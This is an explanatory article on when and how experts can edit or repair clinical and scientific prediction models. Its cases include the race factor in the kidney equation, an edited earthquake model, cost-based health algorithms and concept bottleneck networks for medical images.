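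Critics objected that race is a social category, that it ignores the differences among people within each group, and that the factor made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they might be. Some hospitals stopped applying it. In 2021 the equation's developers compared dropping the factor with refitting the equation without race, using 4,050 new participants with a measured GFR, 579 of them Black. The table gives the median error in each group, in millilitres per minute per 1.73 m² of body surface. The last two columns show each version's estimates for a 50-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL.

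| Version | Error, Black participants | Error, non-Black participants | Estimate if Black | Estimate if not Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With race factor | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 62 | 53 |
| Factor deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 53 | 53 |
| Refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 56 | 56 |

Here refitting does better than deletion for Black patients and worse for everyone else. The two groups' errors differ by 7.6 in both versions, compared with 3.2 in the original equation.

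The asthma example had the opposite result partly because an inhaler prescription identifies most patients with asthma, so a refitted model can still assign them nearly the same low risk. No variable in the kidney equation identifies Black patients nearly as well, so refitting could not recreate the difference between the groups and mostly spread the average effect of the race factor over everybody. When the developers varied the proportion of Black participants in the training data, the error moved from one group to the other, but the gap between them stayed the same.

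The race factor was also not centred. Its zero point was a non-Black patient, so deleting it gave every Black patient the estimate a non-Black patient would have had. Black participants made up 31.5% of the data behind the 2009 equation. Centring the factor on those data before deleting it would have multiplied everyone's estimate by 1.159 to the power 0.315, or about 1.05. The man in the table would then have had an estimate of 56 whatever his race, as with the refitted equation. Much of the apparent advantage of refitting for Black patients therefore comes from a different choice of zero point.

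Refitting does seem to have shifted a small part of the effect of race onto age. The refitted equation lowers the estimate less for each year of age than the 2009 equation did. For a non-Black man with a creatinine of 1.5, its result is about 3% higher than the 2009 result at age 20 and 9% higher at age 80. Age probably now serves as a weak proxy for race, because Black people were 14% of the participants under 40 in the training data and 41% of those aged 40 or over.

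The two changes also had different purposes. An editor removes the asthma term to move the predictions away from the recorded deaths. In the kidney study, doctors wanted to know the measured GFR, so a larger error was a real loss. *Demographics & eGFR Accuracy*, a page from NIDDK, the American government's institute for kidney research, also warns that the 2021 equation may widen the difference in error between Black and non-Black people.

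Median error alone isn't enough to choose the best version. The share of Black participants whose estimate was within 30% of the measured value was 85% with the race factor, 86% with the factor deleted and 87% after refitting, too close to tell the versions apart. The direction of an error can also matter more than its size. An estimate that is too high may delay diagnosis and referral, while one that is too low may lead doctors to diagnose a disease the patient doesn't have or needlessly withhold a drug that is unsafe for weak kidneys.

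The developers estimated that, across the United States, refitting would raise the proportion of Black adults classified as having chronic kidney disease from 14.3% to 16.3%, an increase of about 0.6 million people. Among other adults, the proportion would fall from 11.7% to 10.3%, a decrease of about 3.1 million people. Deletion would have raised the proportion among Black adults to 17.8% without changing anyone else's diagnosis.

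Adding a second measurement helped more than either repair. An equation without race that combined creatinine with cystatin C, another substance that the kidneys clear from the blood, underestimated GFR by 0.1 in Black participants and overestimated it by 2.9 in other participants. A task force of American kidney specialists still recommended the refitted creatinine equation for immediate use because laboratories already measured creatinine routinely.

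### What happened to patients after the change

The clearest consequences so far concern kidney transplants. In the United States, patients who are not yet on dialysis can start building up waiting time once their estimated GFR falls to 20. Suppose the 2009 equation gave a Black patient an estimate of 22. Without the race factor, the estimate would have been 19, and the patient could have started building up waiting time earlier.

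According to OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*, in June 2022 the board of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets transplant policy, prohibited calculations of kidney function that include race. In January 2023 it began correcting the waiting times of people already on the list. SRTR, the national registry of transplant recipients, explains that a hospital had to document that a Black candidate's estimate was above 20 with race included and would have been 20 or below without it. The candidate's waiting time then started from the date of that test.

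HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* reports that 21,119 candidates had their waiting times corrected by June 2025. The figures come from a study of 181,314 candidates by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues. The median gain was 1.7 years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), compared with a usual wait of three to five years. The transplant rate among Black patients rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings immediately after the policy began, then levelled off.

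OPTN (2024) found in its own two-year review that a newly registered Black patient's chance of a transplant within a year had risen by 3.2 percentage points. Deaths on the waiting list fell among Black candidates but also in every other group, so the policy may not have been the cause. CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, reports that 32% of Black candidates' listings received a correction in the year after the policy began, and that these listings had a higher rate of transplants from deceased donors.

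These benefits came from removing the race factor and then restoring the waiting time patients had lost because of it. They don't show that the new equation is more accurate. A candidate who moves up the waiting list moves ahead of someone else, although the overall transplant rate increased during the study.

Other effects look smaller. *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations* (2025) examined 300 Black patients and 10,000 simulated ones, and found that the 2021 equation barely changed which diabetes drugs they could take or at what dose.

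*Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* (2026) compared the versions in a European population. With the race factor, participants of Ghanaian and African Surinamese origin had average estimates 3 to 5 units above those of participants of non-African descent. Without it, their averages were 9 to 10 units below, whether the researchers deleted the factor or used the refitted equation. About 99% of participants kept the same classification as having or not having chronic kidney disease. This is less reassuring if most of them had healthy kidneys, because a healthy person's estimate can fall by ten units without reaching the cut-off.

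### What an edit cost in an earthquake model

Flattening the pneumonia model's age curve above 100 barely reduced accuracy, but Hsiao and colleagues made much larger edits and measured a much larger drop. Their EBM predicted where the 2011 Christchurch earthquake caused lateral spreading, the sideways movement of ground when shaking turns wet soil almost liquid. They had data on 7,291 sites, 3,055 of which had moved more than 0.3 metres.

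Some of what the model had learned contradicted physics. Groundwater less than 0.7 metres below the surface lowered the predicted risk, although shallow groundwater should raise the risk by leaving more of the soil wet. Only 21 training sites had groundwater that shallow, and just two of them had spread. The model also gave a low score to sites with both strong shaking and shallow groundwater. Only two of the 35 training sites of this kind had spread.

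Hsiao and colleagues edited the curves for groundwater depth, strength of shaking and distance to the nearest river. They took 100 evenly spaced points along a curve, kept by hand the points whose scores made physical sense, and fitted a smooth S-shaped function to them:

f(x) = c / (1 + exp(−a(x − b))) + d

This function either only rises or only falls, and it levels off at both ends. It fitted the river curve badly, so they used a single step for that curve instead. They reasoned that a riverbank gives the ground a free edge to slide towards, which matters only close to the river.

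To update the interaction terms, Hsiao and colleagues added the two new curves for each pair of edited features to make a new heat map, and rescaled it to the range of the old one. They compared the maps cell by cell on a 30 × 30 grid. Where the scores differed by more than 40% of the old map's range, they used the new score, and elsewhere they kept the old one. For groundwater and shaking, this replaced about 12% of the cells.

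One weakness of the method is that a sum of two separate curves contains no interaction. In the replaced cells, shaking also affects the prediction twice, once through the shaking curve and again through the heat map. Partly for this reason, the edits increased the influence of shaking. The average size of the contribution rose from 0.53 to 0.75 for the shaking curve and from 0.52 to 0.81 for the term that combines river distance and shaking.

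Hsiao and colleagues also left the original model's most influential term, an interaction between shaking and elevation, unchanged because they could not say what its correct shape would be. The edited model may therefore still lower the predicted risk as shaking increases at some elevations, even though its shaking curve only rises. They report that an overall SHAP analysis, which includes the interactions, showed risk increasing with shaking as expected, but this general pattern doesn't guarantee the right direction at every site.

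| Measure on test sites | Original EBM | Edited EBM |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| AUC | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Precision (share of predicted sites that spread) | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Recall (share of spreading sites found) | 0.70 | 0.71 |

The edits corrected 56 predictions on the test sites and made 109 others wrong. Of the new errors, 78 were false alarms at sites that had not spread, and 31 were missed sites that had.

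Some of the extra false alarms may come from a general rise in the scores, which a lower baseline would correct. But changing the baseline cannot affect the AUC, so the fall from 0.88 to 0.80 means the edited model is worse at ranking sites. It lost about a fifth of the original model's advantage over random guessing.

Hsiao and colleagues call this an acceptable trade-off, and their summary reports a loss of 4–5%, which refers only to accuracy. Their example is a site 90 metres from the river that shook strongly but did not spread. The original model predicted this correctly, mainly because the term for river distance and shaking contributed −3.7 to the score. In the edited model the same term contributed +3.2, and the prediction was wrong. That change of 6.9 multiplies the predicted odds of spreading by about 1,000. Hsiao and colleagues prefer the edited model's answer because it agrees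 with physics, and they suggest that the original was right for the wrong reason. The site may have had firm soil, but neither model had data on soil firmness.

If that is what happened, the odd patterns in the original model contained real information about Christchurch. Shallow groundwater and strong shaking may have coincided there with soil that doesn't spread. The original model would then be the better choice for predicting spreading elsewhere in the city. The edited model might do better in another city, where those conditions might not coincide, but Hsiao and colleagues tested both models only on Christchurch. Although a good edit can perform poorly on held-out data, such a result isn't evidence that the edit is good.

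So the argument that the loss in performance is acceptable is incomplete. A test on a different earthquake would show whether the edits help the model outside Christchurch, and adding soil type to the data might remove the need for some of them. Testing each edit separately would also help, because six terms changed at once and the published totals don't show which changes reduced performance.

### A satellite model that found more storms after editing

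Mitchell and colleagues also measured their model before and after editing, using test images that contained 10.7 million pixels. Besides flattening the brightness spike, they stretched the roughness curve and shifted it down, so that slightly rough cloud lowered a pixel's score and very rough cloud raised it more than before.

| | Unedited model | Edited model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct detections | 14,959 | 30,755 |
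| False alarms | 13,891 | 32,424 |
| Missed pixels | 198,196 | 182,400 |
| Recall | 0.070 | 0.144 |
| Precision | 0.519 | 0.487 |
| Heidke skill score | 0.119 | 0.216 |

The Heidke skill score, which compares a model with random forecasts, nearly doubled, although the edited model made slightly more errors in total (214,824 compared with 212,087). Only 2% of the pixels were positive, so a model that detects almost nothing can still classify about 98% of them correctly.

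These figures don't show that the edits improved detection of overshooting tops. Mitchell and colleagues had no labels for the tops, so they trained and tested the model on radar labels for convection, the rising air that produces thunderstorms. Convection covers a much larger area, so even a perfect detector of overshooting tops would miss most of the labelled pixels. The two kinds of data were also slightly misaligned, and some correct detections counted as false alarms. Mitchell and colleagues therefore gave more weight to individual images, where they could compare the detections with what a forecaster would see.

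The gain may also come simply from flagging more pixels. The edited model flagged more than twice as many as the unedited one, with slightly lower precision. Lowering the detection threshold or raising the baseline would also have made the unedited model flag more pixels. A fair comparison would set both models to flag the same number of pixels and then count the correct detections.

Mitchell and colleagues found that editing a model by hand can overfit it, as training can. When they tailored the curves too closely to problems in particular images, the model did worse on others. They recommend using only the training images for the first round of edits and avoiding large changes based on a single example.

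## When is editing the finished model the wrong repair?

The main objection to the asthma edit is that no change to a curve can make a model of past hospital care predict who needs to be hospitalized. To make that decision, a doctor needs to know the patient's risk at home. The records show the risk under the care patients actually received, and removing the asthma term produces an estimate of neither risk.

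### The risk at home and the risk in the records

Let Y = 1 mean that a patient dies, and let x stand for the patient's features. Write Y(home) for what would happen if the doctor sent the patient home, and Y(hospital) for what would happen after admission. Only one of the two ever takes place. The admission decision depends on comparing

P(Y(home) = 1 | X = x) with P(Y(hospital) = 1 | X = x)

A model trained on the records estimates

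P(Y = 1 | X = x)

where Y is the outcome under whatever care each patient got. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, call this the risk "under current care". They consider it dangerous to give less treatment to patients for whom it is low, because it may be low only thanks to the treatment.

In the earlier invented example, 20% of asthmatic patients would die if sent home, while the recorded death rates were 8.6% for asthmatic patients and 11% for others. If an editor removes the asthma term, the model predicts a risk of about 11% for a patient with asthma, which is the recorded risk for someone of the same age and with the same test results who doesn't have asthma. This overstates the patient's risk under current care and is little more than half the risk at home. A hospital that sends home everyone below 10% would now correctly admit the patient, but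 one with a cut-off of 12% would still send the patient home, where the risk of death is 20%.

The objection applies to patients without asthma too. Nobody in the real pneumonia records stayed at home, so all 56 terms of the additive model describe patients in hospital, and correcting one term doesn't change that for the other 55. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies of models for ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. All 58 studies used only patients who had received ECMO, yet 11 were meant to help doctors decide whether to start it.

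### Why a cautious edit may still be safer

Caruana and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They write that changing or randomising patients' care just to collect unbiased data is usually unethical, so developers have to learn from the data they have. If the hospital is going to use some version of the model, the edited version at least errs towards admitting asthmatic patients.

That reply assumes that doctors know the direction of the error. They do for asthma, but it is less clear that they do for chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The reply also assumes that an unnecessary admission does less harm than a wrong discharge, which may not be true when beds are short and admitting one patient delays another's admission. Finally, it assumes that no other term in the model still reflects the effect.

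The edited model is safer than the unedited one, but it also has to be compared with care without a model. The doctors in the records were already sending asthmatic patients to intensive care, so if a doctor sends even a few of them home because of the edited model, those patients are worse off than before. In the invented example, asthma would have to add about 0.7 to the score of an otherwise similar patient to raise the predicted risk from 11% to 20%, so an editor who only sets asthma's contribution to zero removes the false reassurance but still leaves out most of the danger.

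Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, call the claim that prediction models without a causal basis may be futile or harmful "overstated and misleading". They argue that such models aim to estimate how likely an outcome is, which doesn't require knowing what would happen if someone intervened. Van Geloven and colleagues agree that an ordinary prediction can be useful for planning care or offering psychological support. The disagreement has little bearing on the pneumonia model, because its purpose was to change where patients received treatment.

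### Predicting risk under a stated treatment

The more thorough repair is to estimate the risk under a treatment that the developers name in advance. *Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) shows how much the choice matters, using data from 2,045 Dutch patients who had started dialysis, 749 of whom later received a kidney transplant. The table gives four ten-year risks for the same 50-year-old on haemodialysis.

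| Question | Risk |
|---|---|
| Will the patient die, if transplants continue as in recent years? | 43% |
| Will the patient die before getting a transplant? | 34% |
| Will the patient either die or get a transplant? | 95% |
| Would the patient die if nobody received transplants? | 59–62% |

Only the last figure describes life without the treatment, so only that one can help with a decision about the treatment. It is written P(T(never treated) ≤ 10 years | X = x), where T is the time of death. The other three depend on how doctors allocated kidneys during the study. (The model used only age and type of dialysis, so the figures are an illustration, and the range in the last row comes from four methods of estimation.)

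Estimating the last row requires three assumptions. *Exchangeability* means that the data include everything that affected both the choice of treatment and the outcome. *Consistency* means that a patient's untreated outcome would be the same in a world without the treatment as it is in this one. *Positivity* means that some patients of every kind went untreated, or that enough similar patients did for a model to estimate the missing outcomes. Developers also need the dates when treatment started and repeated measurements of the patient's condition, because doctors change their treatment decisions as patients get better or worse.

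One common method gives extra weight to untreated patients who resemble treated ones. An untreated patient who had a 25% chance of remaining untreated counts as four people. The outcomes in the weighted group then provide an estimate of what would have happened if nobody had received the treatment.

The method has problems when applied to asthma. Suppose the records held 1,000 asthmatic patients, 50 of them went home, and 10 of those 50 died. The estimated risk at home is 20%, with a 95% interval from roughly 11% to 33%. If the doctors sent home the patients who looked least ill and never recorded how they looked, exchangeability fails and the true risk at home for the other patients is higher than the estimate. If no asthmatic patient in the records went home, positivity fails because there are no patients treated at home to weight.

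Including the treatment as a feature in the model doesn't avoid these assumptions. Van Geloven and colleagues (2024) examine PREDICT, a cardiovascular disease model built on data from over 400,000 people in New Zealand. For one woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication, the model predicts a five-year risk of 11%. Changing the entry to "no medication" lowers the predicted risk to 8%, probably because past high blood pressure, which the model doesn't include, both led doctors to prescribe the drug and raised the risk. Training only on people who don't take the drug would also give about 8%. A clinician could reverse the medication term by hand, but the model contains no estimate of how much the drug lowers risk.

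An edit can also count the same harm twice. An English study of more than 17 million adults during the covid-19 pandemic found a lower risk of death among current smokers, after adjusting for conditions that included respiratory disease. The researchers had warned against a causal reading, but according to van Geloven and colleagues the result almost led France to leave smokers out of its shielding policy. Smoking causes respiratory disease, so the model's terms for those conditions already included part of smoking's harm. If an editor set the smoking term to the full harm of smoking, the model would count part of that harm twice for a smoker with lung disease.

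Randomised trials avoid most of these difficulties, but they tend to be small and to exclude many of the patients a hospital sees. A compromise is to take only the size of the treatment effect from them. *Treatment Drop-in* (Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia, 2021) discusses a study that used outside evidence of this kind to correct a model for people who began treatment after their risk was calculated, and calls the approach pragmatic and promising. QRISK3, a British model that helps doctors decide who should take statins, has this problem because some people in its data started statins during the ten years of follow-up. Such a correction resembles an edit, except that the number comes from a study rather than a clinician's judgement. For patients with asthma and pneumonia, a trial that sent those at high risk home would be hard to justify.

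### Accurate models that harm patients

A model can have a curve that every clinician would approve and still do harm through the treatment rule based on it. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and treats only patients with a good predicted outcome. The model correctly learns that fast-growing tumours shorten survival. But these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients it would have helped.

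With invented survival rates and equal numbers of the two kinds of tumour, the effect looks like this.

| Policy | Survival, slow-growing | Survival, fast-growing | Survival, all | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 70% | 50% | 60% | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 70% | 30% | 50% | 0.70 |

The new policy causes one patient in ten to die, yet the model's AUC rises. There is no reason to edit the growth curve, because it is correct. The hospital needs to know how much each patient gains from treatment.

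In the pneumonia case the hospital would treat patients with a high predicted risk, so the pattern reverses. Sending asthmatic patients home would raise the death rate among patients the model ranks as low-risk, and the AUC would fall, which would be a useful warning. But van Amsterdam and colleagues show that the AUC also falls when a hospital starts giving an effective treatment to previously untreated high-risk patients, since fewer of them then die, so someone who sees only the AUC can't tell whether deaths rose among low-risk patients or fell among high-risk ones.

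Calibration is no better as a safety check. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated before and after a hospital starts using it, the hospital either hasn't changed anyone's treatment or has changed it only where treatment makes no difference. In the radiotherapy example, the model would predict 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but 30% would survive.

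Their proofs cover a simple case, with one yes-or-no feature and a past policy that treated everybody or nobody. They apply only loosely to asthmatic patients with pneumonia, who had received different care from the rest. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* illustrates the danger with a hypothetical model used to rule out ECMO for anyone with less than a 10% chance of survival. If that excludes people who have had a stem-cell transplant, their survival may get worse, and later improvements in ECMO would go unnoticed because none of them receive it.

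### When the model predicts the wrong outcome

Many American health systems use an algorithm to choose which patients with complex needs receive extra support. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one that predicted each patient's future health-care costs. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, a score in the 97th percentile or above automatically identified a patient for the programme, and the patient's doctor helped decide when the score was in the 55th to 96th percentile.

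The algorithm predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score. Black patients received less care for the same illnesses, so their care cost less. They made up 17.7% of the patients whom the algorithm selected automatically, and the researchers calculated that the figure would have been 46.5% without the bias.

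A clinician who inspected a model that predicts cost curve by curve might find nothing wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of care a year for a white patient and $1,500 for a Black patient, and that the model's only feature is last year's cost. Its curve is a rising straight line, as anyone would expect, and it predicts next year's cost correctly for both groups. But a white patient whose care cost $6,000 has three conditions, while a Black patient with the same cost has four. Because cost is the only feature, no edit to its curve can give these two patients different scores.

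The researchers repaired the model by training on a different outcome. Working with the manufacturer, which had confirmed the bias in its own data on more than 3.5 million patients, they combined predicted cost with a prediction of how many active chronic conditions a patient would have. This reduced the bias by 86% according to Chicago Booth, or 84% according to Healthcare Dive, a trade news site. According to NIHCM, a health-care research foundation, the measure of bias was the number of extra chronic conditions that Black patients had compared with white patients at the same score.

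The new target counts a chronic condition only after a doctor has diagnosed it, and people who see doctors less often probably have more undiagnosed illness. The 84–86% therefore measures progress towards equal numbers of *recorded* conditions. Developers can at least compare candidate targets without much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) tested a method for doing so on total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions, using the records of 1,024 patients.

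Sometimes no better target exists. In that case it may help to train without one of the features, even if the feature makes the model more accurate. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, work out when. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the recorded stand-in, Z the doubtful feature and X the other features. If the model is linear in Z, then leaving Z out improves predictions of Y whenever

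Cov(Y, Z | X) and Cov(Y′, Z | X)

have opposite signs on average.

Their main example is arrest as a stand-in for crime. If two people have the same number of past arrests, the one who lives where there are more police is more likely to be arrested again, but has probably committed fewer crimes, since it took fewer to build up the same record. A medical equivalent might be distance from a clinic. Of two patients with the same past costs, the one who lives further away may well be sicker and yet cost less next year. A model that predicts cost would learn to give patients lower scores for living further away.

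Developers can calculate the covariance with the stand-in outcome from their data, but the covariance with the true outcome depends on something nobody recorded. Someone therefore has to judge its sign, and clinicians may be better placed to do that than developers.

### Requiring a shape during training

A developer who knows that a feature can't lower risk may impose that rule before training or on the finished curve. If the rule is in place during training, the model's other terms can adjust to it, as Caruana's example of two copies of one feature showed.

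In the earlier invented example, the original linear model gave asthma an effect of −4 percentage points and an inhaler prescription an effect of +1. Suppose the developer retrains the model by least squares but requires the asthma effect to be zero or higher. Because the best fit without this rule has a negative asthma effect, the best permitted fit has an asthma effect of exactly zero. The inhaler effect then becomes −2, the value that fits best without asthma, so the rule produces the same model as deleting the asthma column and refitting. If the developer instead sets the asthma effect to zero in the finished model, the inhaler effect stays at +1.

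Adding a second rule, that an inhaler can't lower risk either, stops the model from using inhaler use as a proxy for asthma. Both effects become zero, and the model gives every patient the average risk of 10.6%. This protects asthmatic patients at a 10% cut-off, but the predictions no longer reflect the real extra risk of inhaler users. With dozens of correlated features, a developer would need a rule for every possible proxy.

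The adjustment helps when the unwanted shape is an accident of the sample. If risk dips at one blood pressure because a few patients happened to survive, the other terms can account for what was different about those patients, and the model will usually fit better than one with the dip flattened afterwards. When the shape comes from past treatment, the same adjustment moves the treatment effect into the other terms, where it is harder to see.

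### Asking experts before the final fit

Gennatas and colleagues (2020), in *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, consulted clinicians between two rounds of training. They first trained a model on intensive care records and extracted 126 if-then rules for predicting death in hospital. Each rule defined a group of patients, such as those above a certain age with a certain test result. Fifteen clinicians then judged each group's risk relative to that of patients overall, and the researchers compared those judgements with the death rates in the data.

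The clinicians' judgments matched the data on most rules. The largest disagreements led the researchers to one miscoded variable and one hidden confounder, a factor that affected both the feature and the outcome. When the researchers filtered out the rules with strong disagreement, the model performed better on new data and needed fewer training records.

With this approach, clinicians answer a more definite question than whether a curve looks acceptable, and fifteen opinions are stronger evidence than that of the one physician behind most of the edits described earlier. It would probably have caught the asthma rule, because clinicians would have rated those patients as high risk. But a question about a group's risk doesn't specify what care the patients receive, so a clinician who pictures an asthmatic patient in intensive care might agree with the data that the risk is low. And because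 the model is retrained after the filtering, other rules can take over the effect of a deleted one. The method is best suited to finding faults in the data, which the developers should then correct at the source.

### Choosing among equally accurate models

Training normally returns one model, although many others would have fitted almost as well. Statisticians call these the *Rashomon set*, after the film in which several witnesses describe the same event differently. If L(f) is the average error of model f, and f* is the best model, the set contains every f for which

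L(f) ≤ (1 + ε) · L(f*)

where ε is a small tolerance, such as 0.01. Instead of changing a finished model, an expert can choose from this set a model that has no objectionable curves.

When a pattern affects few patients, the choice is wide. In the earlier example, one patient in ten has asthma and the baseline is −2.2. Suppose, for simplicity, that patients without asthma keep a predicted risk of 10.0% and that the original predictions match the recorded death rates exactly. The table uses log loss, the error that training minimises for yes-or-no outcomes.

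| Asthma's contribution for patients who have it | Their predicted risk | Increase in average error |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3, as learned | 7.6% | none |
| 0, effect removed | 10.0% | 0.11% |
| +0.3, redrawn | 13.0% | 0.47% |

With a tolerance of 1%, the Rashomon set includes a model in which asthma lowers a patient's predicted risk, one in which it has no effect, and one in which it raises the risk. The expert can reject the first with almost no loss in measured accuracy, but can't use the set to decide which of the other two is right, because both are meant to differ from the records.

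In *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023) made it practical to search the additive models that are nearly as accurate as the best one. Near the best model, the error is roughly a quadratic function of the heights of the steps in the curves, so the good models with steps in the same places roughly fill an ellipsoid around it. A program can search the ellipsoid for the most accurate model that meets a requirement, such as risk never falling with age. As with a constraint imposed during training, all the curves can shift to meet the requirement, and proxy variables can take over an effect.

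Experts may also want a model that lies outside the set. In *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control*, Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2026) trained an EBM to imitate a neural network that decides when an offshore wind farm should reduce its output. One curve made the farm keep deviating from its schedule in the same direction. That made sense if the farm had reduced output deliberately, but not if the wind forecast had been wrong. An expert couldn't have justified the curve to the grid operator, so Bruninx and colleagues replaced it with an interaction term that accounted for the forecast error, and retrained the model.

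| Controller | Match with the neural network (R²) | Average cost (€ per MW per 15 minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| No control | – | 3.22 |
| Simple price rule | – | 1.47 |
| Full EBM | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| EBM with terms chosen by experts | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| The same, trained with more weight on valuable decisions | 0.57 | 0.58 |

The experts' choices raised the cost by three-quarters, from €0.36 to €0.63, but the farm still paid less than half of what it would have under the price rule. These figures come from a simulation based on six months of real Belgian data. Unlike a hospital's records, the simulation included the effect of the controller's own decisions on prices. The extra cost is therefore a fairer measure of what the experts gave up than a drop in AUC would be in a hospital.

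### Which repair suits which fault?

| Fault | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| An odd shape where there are few patients | Risk falls above age 100 | Edit the finished curve |
| Wrong or ambiguous codes in the data | A heart rate of zero means "normal" or "not recorded" | Correct the data and refit. If the original values are lost, leave the feature out |
| A curve that breaks a known direction by chance | Small dips in a rising curve | Require the direction during training, or edit afterwards and check the interaction terms |
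| Past treatment hides a danger, and some similar patients went untreated | Later statin use lowers recorded heart risk | Predict the risk under a stated treatment |
| Past treatment hides a danger, and nearly everyone received it | Asthma in the pneumonia records | Make a cautious edit without refitting and check the proxies, or don't use the model to send these patients home |
| The recorded outcome is a poor stand-in | Cost in place of illness | Train on a better outcome. If there is none, consider leaving out features that mislead |
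| A sound prediction with a harmful rule attached | Radiotherapy only for patients expected to live longest | Change the rule, using estimates of who benefits from treatment |
| Several equally accurate models with different curves | One model has a strong race effect and another has almost none | Compare the models before choosing one, and check predictions for each group |

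## Can a neural network be repaired by experts?

An editor can delete the asthma term from an additive model because the model stores asthma's effect in one labelled place. A neural network for images has no such place. It combines thousands of pixels, which have no medical meaning individually, through many layers to make a prediction. Before a clinician can repair the network, someone has to divide it into parts the clinician can recognise.

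Suppose a hospital trains a network to decide from photographs whether a skin lesion is malignant. The hospital's doctors often draw on the skin with a purple pen beside lesions that worry them, so the network learns to treat purple ink as a sign of cancer. The network works well on the hospital's own photographs but may miss melanomas at a clinic where nobody draws on the skin.

Machine-learning researchers call such a cue a shortcut. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a toolkit for detecting shortcuts in medical images, lists several. In one dataset, scanner identity predicted hip fractures perfectly. In another, networks used chest drains as a sign of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors use drains to treat the condition, so a network that relies on them identifies patients who have already been treated. *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification* cites covid-19 detectors that relied on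 text markers and image borders.

### Concept bottleneck models

The first part of a concept bottleneck model scores an image for concepts that clinicians can name, such as irregular streaks in a lesion. The second part, usually linear, turns those scores into a prediction. In the original design, people had to label the concepts in every training image, which is rarely practical.

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, add the concepts to a network that someone has already trained. For each concept they take 50 pairs of images with and without it and find the boundary that best separates the two groups' internal activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to its answer. The direction perpendicular to that boundary, cᵢ, represents the concept. A new image with activations z then gets

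scoreᵢ = ⟨z, cᵢ⟩ / ‖cᵢ‖² and prediction = b + Σ wᵢ · scoreᵢ

The expert sees a list of concepts and their weights. Correcting a concept score changes the prediction for one patient, while changing a weight affects all patients. Suppose the skin network has weights of 0.6 for ink, 0.5 for irregular streaks and 0.4 for a blue-whitish veil, a sign of melanoma. The dermatologist sets the ink weight to zero and can then scale up the other two to keep the total at 1.5, which gives 0.83 for streaks and 0.67 for the veil. Neither step involves retraining.

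Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested these edits on everyday photographs. In each of ten tests, the training images tied an object to an irrelevant cue (for example, every table appeared with a dog), and the test images did not. Deleting the cue's weight raised average accuracy from 65.6% to 68.6%, and rescaling raised it to 75.0%. Retraining on images from the new setting reached 85.9%.

They then asked 30 machine-learning practitioners to choose which concepts to delete, without telling them the cue. The volunteers spent about 34 seconds on each model and raised accuracy on the affected object from 62.0% to 71.9%, whereas deleting the same number of concepts at random lowered it to 60.4%. People can evidently find a shortcut in a list of ten concepts when it is as easy to recognize as a cat on a keyboard, but a doubtful sign in an ultrasound image would be harder to judge.

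There is less evidence from medicine. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, describes a skin cancer model that presents its reasoning as a logical formula. An expert can remove dark corners, hairs or rulers from that formula. *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests fast ways to update a model after someone deletes a concept, using 36,369 records from a study of knee arthritis. But it deletes concepts at random, so the results don't show whether an expert could repair a real fault.

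In *Beyond Explanation*, Thapa, Quest and colleagues (2026) worked with ovarian ultrasound images from the Mayo Clinic and 34 concepts that clinical experts helped to choose. When the model makes a wrong prediction, a program looks for the smallest set of concepts that it can switch to "present" or "absent" to correct it. The program then adds the altered scores to the training data with the correct diagnosis and retrains the final layer. Accuracy stayed at 85.0% on the ordinary test set. On 644 cases from a different distribution, it rose from 74.0% to 75.3%, or about eight more correct answers. On chest x-rays, it rose from 57% to 59%. Thapa and colleagues report that domain experts evaluated the predictions and interventions, but they give no figures from that evaluation.

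It is also unclear why this method should weaken a shortcut. If the skin network classifies a benign lesion as malignant because of the ink, the program would switch ink to "absent" and add a benign example without ink. That example is consistent with the shortcut, whereas the network needs benign examples with ink to learn to ignore it.

### Prototype networks

A prototype network compares parts of a new image with stored patches from training images, called prototypes. It finds the best match for each prototype anywhere in the image, and a linear layer computes a weighted sum of the match scores. A dermatologist who wants to know why the network classified a lesion as malignant can look at the matched pairs of patches, one from the new photograph and one from a training photograph. If a prototype shows purple ink, the dermatologist can see that the network is using the ink as a shortcut.

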